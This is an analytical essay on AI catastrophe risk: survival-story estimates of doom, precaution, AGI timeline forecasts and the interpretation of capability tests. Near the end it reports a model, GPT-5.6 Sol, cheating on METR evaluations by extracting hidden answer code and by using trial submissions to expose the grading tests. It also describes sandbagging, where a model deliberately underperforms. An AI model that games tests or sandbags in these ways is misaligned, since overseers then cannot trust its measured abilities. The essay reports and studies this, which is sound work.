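If a small probability of a large harm can justify a precaution, an unlimited harm seems to justify any precaution. Suppose human extinction would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss. Banning computers would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion. Most people take this to show that something is wrong with the reasoning.

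One reply is that the same reasoning also supports the opposite policy. Banning computers might slightly raise the chance of extinction, for instance by making it harder to spot an asteroid. If extinction is infinitely bad, both policies have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss gives no reason to prefer either one. This reply works against an argument that treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not against one that only compares how likely extinction is under each policy.

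Another reply is that the harm is finite. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 8 billion deaths is an expected loss of 0.008 lives, which would justify only a very small precaution. But someone who also counts the future people who would never live might put the loss at 10^16 lives, which raises the expected loss to 10,000. This reply therefore limits the precautions a tiny probability can justify, but the limit depends on the moral question of whether to count future people.

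The council could also ignore any risk below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This matches how people usually behave; they don't stay indoors to avoid meteorites, for example. But small risks can add up. If there were ten thousand separate risks of one in two million, the council would ignore them all because each is below the cutoff, even though together they come to about 0.5%.

The objection matters less for people who think the probability is large. Someone who gives human extinction a probability of 5% doesn't need to assume infinite harm to argue for expensive precautions, so their opponents have to dispute the 5%.

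### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues, whose argument from large numbers of human-level systems came up earlier, try to estimate this probability by starting from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI, and describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
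- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They say that this approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who now have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories about its destruction. They then raise a difficulty for each story of survival. Investment and recent progress count against a technical plateau, and competition between countries and companies makes a lasting ban hard to agree on. Alignment has to overcome the conflicts over resources and control described earlier.

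Their main argument against oversight is that small risks accumulate over time. Every safety measure depends on something that can fail, such as a shutdown switch or a person watching a screen. If the chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000 each year, humanity has only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 95% chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

The total is very different if the risk falls over time. A yearly risk that starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every decade adds up to only about 1.5%, however long humanity lasts. Cappelen and colleagues accept that better AI could help make AI safer, but they expect new abilities to put danger ahead of safety from time to time, and think that enough of these periods would eventually destroy us. That is true if the periods stay about equally dangerous, but the total risk can stay small if each is much less dangerous than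 the last, and the paper doesn't rule this out.

To combine the stories, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each one succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. If these chances are t, c, a and o, then

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

They define "doom" broadly, as before, so it covers more than extinction. They work out several examples:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
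|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the two chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. Someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% should put the probability of doom between 32% and 81%. The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which appears to be a slip.

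Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To put the total risk below 5%, you would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed. They think the difficulties they raise make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable.

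This calculation is a useful challenge to anyone who says the risk is negligible, because they must then explain where their confidence comes from. But it shifts the burden of proof less than it first appears to, because each survival story is the failure of a premise in an argument for doom, and the calculation is the same as multiplying the probabilities of that argument's premises. Cappelen and colleagues themselves note that denying each premise of an earlier argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung would produce a survival story.

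Who bears the burden of proof matters only when neither side has a good argument. If unproved claims get zero probability, the probability of doom is 100% when the burden falls on the four survival stories and nobody has proved any of them, and 0% when it falls on an unproved premise in the argument for doom. Neither estimate is sensible. Someone who doesn't know whether alignment will work should give it a middling probability, whoever has the burden. Thorstad's demand for strong arguments has the same limitation, because a weak argument for doom leaves the probability of doom near its prior, which needn't be close to zero.

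Dung replied that the list may omit some survival stories, so the method gives only an upper bound. For example, many powerful AI systems might exist, and the aligned ones might hold back the others. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree in principle and are happy to add this as a fifth story, but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason is very likely on the list.

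The comparison is a bit generous to them, because people have been to many parties and know why guests stay away, but nobody has watched a civilisation survive powerful AI. Still, the missing stories would have to be fairly likely to make much difference. For the moderate optimist, an extra story with a 20% chance of success would lower the probability of doom only from 6.25% to 5%.

### Gradual risks

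Vredenburgh objects that the four stories suit sudden disasters better than gradual ones. She borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is one of abrupt catastrophe, such as a nuclear war started on purpose by someone who controls the weapons. An accumulative risk builds up as connected systems weaken, until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh's example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing seemed wrong until reserves were too low everywhere.

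If AI weakened politics, the economy and the armed forces in this way, a technical plateau might not save us, because the AI systems already in use could do the damage. A small accident might not lead to a ban either, since a weakening system can absorb shocks up to the tipping point. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the whole system's resilience, as central banks do when they test whether banks could survive a sudden loss. She also thinks a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing should count as an existential catastrophe.

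Cappelen and colleagues answer that their definition already covers gradual extinction. If fairly weak AI destroyed humanity over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there was no technical plateau in their sense. This reply rescues the calculation but makes a technical plateau less likely, because AI must never become able to destroy us, even slowly. Someone who gave a plateau a 50% chance while thinking only of superintelligence should probably give it less.

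They accept that their definition left out a long future of low wellbeing but doubt that such a future would be common. They ask why AI systems that competed for resources strongly enough to reduce people to subsistence would stop there.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding when to act before a danger is certain. In Vredenburgh's rough version, a decision-maker should not choose a policy that has a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. She argues that the principle may not favour a ban on powerful AI, even if the chance of extinction seems high enough to justify one, because the answer depends on how many decisions you consider together.

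Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model adds a chance of 1 in 100,000. The principle permits each release on its own, even though a thousand releases together carry a risk of about 1%, ten times the limit. It does not specify whether a government should assess each release separately or the whole series. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider one release at a time, as their short-term thinking about climate change suggests.

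Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this as a point about politics, and add that a European ban would do little if America and China carried on. But they think an ideal use of the principle would eventually lead to a ban, for two reasons. First, this year's AI development makes next year's more likely, because people come to depend on AI and find it harder to give up, so a government should count some of the later risk when it decides about this year. Second, if the total risk keeps rising, it must cross the limit at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

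The point about dependence is good because it gives a government that considers a single year a reason to look further ahead. The point about the total crossing the limit is weaker, because it works only if the principle applies to the total, and Vredenburgh objected that the principle doesn't specify whether it does.

Comparing expected costs and benefits largely avoids the problem. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, so that each release has an expected cost of £10 million. The government should then allow releases that each bring £50 million in benefits and refuse those that each bring £5 million, whether it is deciding on one release or a thousand. Grouping the decisions makes no difference because total costs and benefits grow together, whereas under the precautionary principle the total risk grows while the limit stays fixed. This holds only if each release adds about the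 same risk and benefit. With an accumulative risk, the 900th release may be much more dangerous than the first, so the government still has to look at the whole series to estimate what each one adds.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Governments face the same problem without agreed numbers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

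Some participants in the debate answer that AI policy should be "evidence-based", meaning that governments should regulate only when they have strong evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points out that the tobacco industry also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring strong evidence before any regulation gives them a reason not to look for evidence of harm or publish it. The paper concludes that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to register their models, report incidents and admit independent assessors.

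This puts a burden of production on the companies without assuming that their models are dangerous. The city council's case shows why this can be worth the cost. After Anna's first test, the council could spend £10 million on manual controls immediately, or it could run a second test of the same quality, with independent errors, and buy the controls only if the model passed again. A second pass would raise the probability of her claim to about 29%, and a failure would lower it to 0.4%, too low to justify the controls. Excluding the price of the test, testing first has an expected cost of about £4.5 million, which includes the harm if the second test missed a real danger. The council should therefore be willing to pay up to about £5.5 million for the second test.

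That assumes the harm can't happen while the council waits. If Anna is right and the chance of the attack coming before the result is more than about one in three, the council should buy the controls immediately. The evidence dilemma is therefore worse the longer a test takes and the sooner the harm could come. A test for a gradual weakening of institutions, for example, might take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor put a heavier burden on people who want restrictions. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say estimates of extinction risk from AI are such beliefs, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to derive a probability from. A government that banned the open release of AI models would have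 to justify the ban to the people it restricted, and citing experts who put the risk at 5% wouldn't be enough.

Critics are right that the numbers in these calculations are often little more than guesses. A 50% probability assigned to a survival story has far less evidence behind it than a 50% chance of rain. But governments still have to decide, with or without a number, and one that permits a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant can reasonably ask for a justification too, even if experts disagree about the chance of an explosion.

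The demand for justification is most persuasive against severe restrictions that would be hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on open models. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes little effort and would be useful whether the risk is large or small. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than their views about catastrophe might suggest. They disagree mainly about what a government should do if the evidence is still inconclusive after a serious effort to collect it.

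## Arguing that a capability level will be reached

The reach premise, that real systems will attain a given level of ability, is a forecast about technology. Many people reject such forecasts as too wild before looking at the details. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines this reaction and asks how much evidence it would take to overcome it. Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

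### "That's too wild" as a prior

Karnofsky suggests that people who call a claim too wild usually have in mind a simple view of it that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the simple view is that almost none of the perhaps millions of startups end up like Google. That gives a low prior, and she then has to explain what makes her company different. Claims about AI are harder to judge this way because several simple views are available, and they give very different priors.

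The lowest prior comes from the whole of human history. Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, because AI could shape what happens for billions of years. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. So the chance that a century picked at random is the most important one is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even starting from 1 in 1,000, reaching 15% requires evidence about 180 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

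Karnofsky replies that this century is far from random. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the centuries before, and AI research is less than a hundred years old. He also thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of those centuries a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. He admits that this figure is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

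But these priors are about a stronger claim than the reach premise. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without making this the most important century, because later centuries might bring several more changes of the same size. Karnofsky gives the two claims different probabilities. If transformative AI arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a civilisation lasting billions of years. Starting from a two-thirds chance of transformative AI and using 50% for each step gives about 33% and then 17%, close to the ends of his range for the claim about the century. Someone who finds that claim incredible can still accept the forecast about the technology.

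### Counting years of failure

A more relevant prior comes from how long people have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson (2021) defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

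The simplest way for this person to make a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that n years already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

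m/(n + m + 1).

By the end of 2021, people had failed to build AGI for 65 years, so the chance of AGI in the following 15 years was 15/81, or about 19%. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, the chance for the remaining 10 years will be 10/81, or about 12%.

As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the rule has an absurd consequence. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and a forecaster who ignored this in 1956 would still be too optimistic 65 years later.

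Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance of success for the first year. If it is 1/N, then in the version he prefers, the chance of success within m years after n failures is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's best guess is that N is about 300. With the 64 failures he counted up to 2020 and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%.

### Choosing a reference class

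The value of N depends on what kind of project AGI is, so Davidson looks at the record of several kinds. One is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. The others include technologies that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 per year. The table uses his estimates, and its last column comes from the formula above.

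| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |
| Ambitious technology, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4% |
| Ambitious technology, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |

The choice of class changes the forecast by a factor of more than 20. Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak.

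Davidson's central figure of 8% is higher than 4% because he considers research effort and computing power as well as calendar time. If success depends on the growth of research effort, the chance by 2036 is about 8%, and if it depends on the growth of computing power, about 15%. Both were growing so fast that a large share of all the effort ever made would fall in the years to 2036. He gives each of the three methods a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is about 8%, and his fuller calculation, which adjusts the weights for the failures so far, gives the same result. His central estimates are 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

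The calculation weakens the common argument that decades of failure make success unlikely soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

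Critics object to the reference classes. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* says that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson uses this point to limit his own estimate. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies and each had a 1 in 50 chance per year, nearly two would arrive every decade, but he expects fewer than one every two decades. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability.

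That seems too harsh if the aim is to measure the burden of proof. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 requires evidence that is about 7 times more likely if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. Moving from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires a factor of 8. Ordinary evidence can be that strong, but a factor of 180 is much harder to find. However, the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, so it is a poor guide once that evidence is available.

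### Reviewing Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky's higher figures come mostly from other sources, including a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of when training a model as big as a human brain would become affordable. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco checked whether his conclusions follow from these two sources and Davidson's report. They combined the three in several ways and got probabilities between 27% and 41% by 2060, somewhat below his 50%. They still thought his forecast reasonable, because the survey and the brain-based estimate each gave about 50% for that date, and by their method Davidson's report deserved only 5% of the weight.

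They mainly criticised how he presented the forecast. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", which is too vague for anyone to check. He didn't explain how much weight he gave each source. He disclosed that six of the nine pieces of research he listed were Open Philanthropy's own. Outside experts had reviewed most of that research, but an organisation that chooses the questions and the methods can still influence the answer.

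Some sceptics would set aside any forecast like this until a mature field of experts agrees on it. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, accepts that no such field exists, but thinks waiting for one would be a mistake, as it would have been early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He is suspicious of any reasoning that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't. This is a good argument about the practical burden of proof but a weaker one about what to believe, because a rule of rejecting every such claim would be right in every century but one.

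### Extending a trend

Much of the other evidence for the reach premise consists of trends. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every year for seven years. Someone who expects it to keep doubling may say that a doubter has to explain why it would stop. The doubter may reply that no such trend lasts forever, so the believer has to explain why this one will continue.

Laplace's rule gives a rough way to divide the burden of proof if we treat each year as a chance for the trend to break. After seven years without a break, the chance that the trend lasts one more year is 8/9, or 89%. The chance is 50% that it lasts eight more years and 29% that it lasts twenty more. So anyone who predicts either a break next year or another two decades of the trend needs a specific reason.

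Knowing what drives the trend can provide such a reason. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and someone who expects it to end can point out that a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. When nobody understands the causes, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They think Moore's law would have, as long as technological civilisation survived and perhaps kept its free markets. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next revolution from the arrival of large brains, hunting, farming and industry, does worse on this test. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry might have arrived much later, and the model would have predicted a different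 date.

Forecasts based on economic growth have a similar weakness. Karnofsky describes AI that might make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more. Sceptics point out that it has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and he replies that over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated. One projection of that acceleration, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, has growth becoming "explosive" (Open Philanthropy's term for more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* also warns that its model can't fully accommodate anything as sudden as the industrial revolution. And a forecaster who used only data from the 1960s onwards would find that growth has slowed.

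The same history therefore supports a forecast of acceleration, steady growth or decline, depending on where the forecaster starts. Karnofsky says only that this history doesn't rule out transformative AI this century, which is a fair reading. He also says that recent steady growth makes him more sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

### The forecasting record

Another argument for a high burden of proof is that AI forecasters have always been too optimistic. A historical review cited by Karnofsky found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this account, there was one long period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is weaker evidence against new forecasts than a false alarm every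 decade would be.

Armstrong and colleagues found that predicted dates for human-level AI were scattered widely, and that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its time, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field, was much closer to the truth. Sceptics of technology make bad forecasts too. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a ten-person plane, "There will never be a bigger plane built." These failures are a reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one.

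Recent forecasts are easier to grade because they contain numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

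So far, the panel has tended to underestimate test scores. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and says that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on three other tests. A reader cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving 5, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them.

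It happened again in spring 2026. The institute asked experts to forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

More aggressive forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The project had predicted that the best score on one coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only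 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The project graded its own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace. For the length of coding tasks, progress was at 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace of a central forecast from the project's model. At 65% of the original speed, the jump to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

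Outcomes in 2025 and early 2026 therefore fell between the panel's median forecast and the scenario. It would be reasonable to move the panel's dates for more advanced AI somewhat earlier, but nobody can calculate how far, because a model can improve quickly on short, well-defined problems while still being unable to do most of a job. There is also little basis for trusting one kind of forecaster over another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

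### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts of "AGI" can differ by decades partly because they describe different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercial system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier stage, the full automation of coding.

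| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Software that matches humans at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals in all non-physical work | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
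| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Medians of 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and the early 2030s (Eli Lifland) |

The median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Since the median expert gives that an 80% chance, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected an error that arose from an earlier question of this kind. titotal, the blogger who wrote about the falling apple, explained the error in detail.

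Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026 showed a much earlier date, October 2032, for the "first general AI system". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's definition is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires skill with robots, which most remote office work doesn't need. But it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may affect their answers.

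Individual forecasters also revise their predictions in response to recent events. According to FutureSearch (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

### Beyond human level

None of these forecasts is about an ideal system. An AI that met the institute's standard would outperform nine in ten professionals at their own work, but it might still be unable to factor a 300-digit product or predict the twelfth bounce of a pinball. If a danger requires capability well above human level, the forecaster also has to say how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level.

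Some forecasters expect that to happen quickly because AI will take over the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence is about one year, and Lifland's is about two. Thorstad disputes the more general "singularity hypothesis", that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the hypothesis requires sustained fast growth, although good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He also argues that a single slow step, such as running experiments, can hold up everything else. He therefore places a heavy burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders.

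The disagreement is largely about how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability doubles the speed of the work, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and ability would mathematically become infinite after four years. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress keeps slowing.

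No real system could follow the first path to its end, since data, energy and hardware would run short. But the second path may not be safe either, because ability would still be eight times as great in less than five years. That could be enough to cross a danger threshold only a little above human level.

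## Showing that a system has or has not reached a level

Nobody can check a forecast about future AI until the date arrives, but people can test existing systems. A test usually gives better evidence that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network by itself, it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it unclear instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

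### What a failed test shows

Testers use the word "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a system's full ability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can break into the network. Its test misses 40% of the models that could do it, and never passes one that couldn't. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.12/0.82,

or about 15%. A pass would have settled the matter, but a failure only halves the probability. How much further it could fall depends on the elicitation:

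| Share of capable models that the test misses | Chance that the model is capable after it fails |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.8% |

To be 99% sure that the model can't do the task, the company would need a test that misses no more than about 2.4% of capable models. It could also run a second test as good as the first, which would lower the 15% chance that the model is capable to about 6% if the tests made independent mistakes. But if both tests give the model too little memory, a capable model will fail both for the same reason, and the second failure will add almost no evidence that the model can't do the task.

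A pass proves that a model is capable only if incapable models cannot pass. If 5% of them did, perhaps because they had seen the answers in training, a pass would raise the probability that the model is capable to 84% instead of 100%. After a failure, the probability would still be about 15%.

More attempts also make a failure more informative, because a short test can easily miss a rare success, as in the earlier example of the 20-step attack.

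A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, giving it more attempts doesn't help. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the risks the company is still learning to measure.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies' policies call for tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, usually during training, before release and after release. Testing after release matters because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no testers can draw out everything that internet users eventually will, so companies should set their thresholds below the level that worries them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how employees using a model built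 for long tasks ran into failures that none of the existing tests had captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on these failures.

### The same model with a different memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. To test a language model, researchers need a harness, which is software that shows the model each screen and sends its moves back to the game.

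OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports switching to a harness that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the new one. Because the model itself hadn't changed, its earlier failures were poor evidence of what it couldn't do.

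The difference was even more striking for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives the model's September 2026 scores with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "Provider Adapter", uses the kind of memory features that had helped Sol.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
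|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest with the standard harness. Using the standard harness is a bit like making a chess player forget their thinking after every move and rely on a notepad.

ARC Prize reports both results because they have different uses. Its standard harness treats every company's model alike, so that score is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, however, because a malicious user will choose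 whichever harness works best.

Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels, an efficiency ARC Prize hadn't expected so soon. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much human work has neither. ARC Prize also thinks a true general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do. ARC Prize therefore did not claim that Astra had reached general intelligence. When it launched the test, it had said that even solving it would not be proof.

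### When the model cheats

Cheating makes successes hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

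METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

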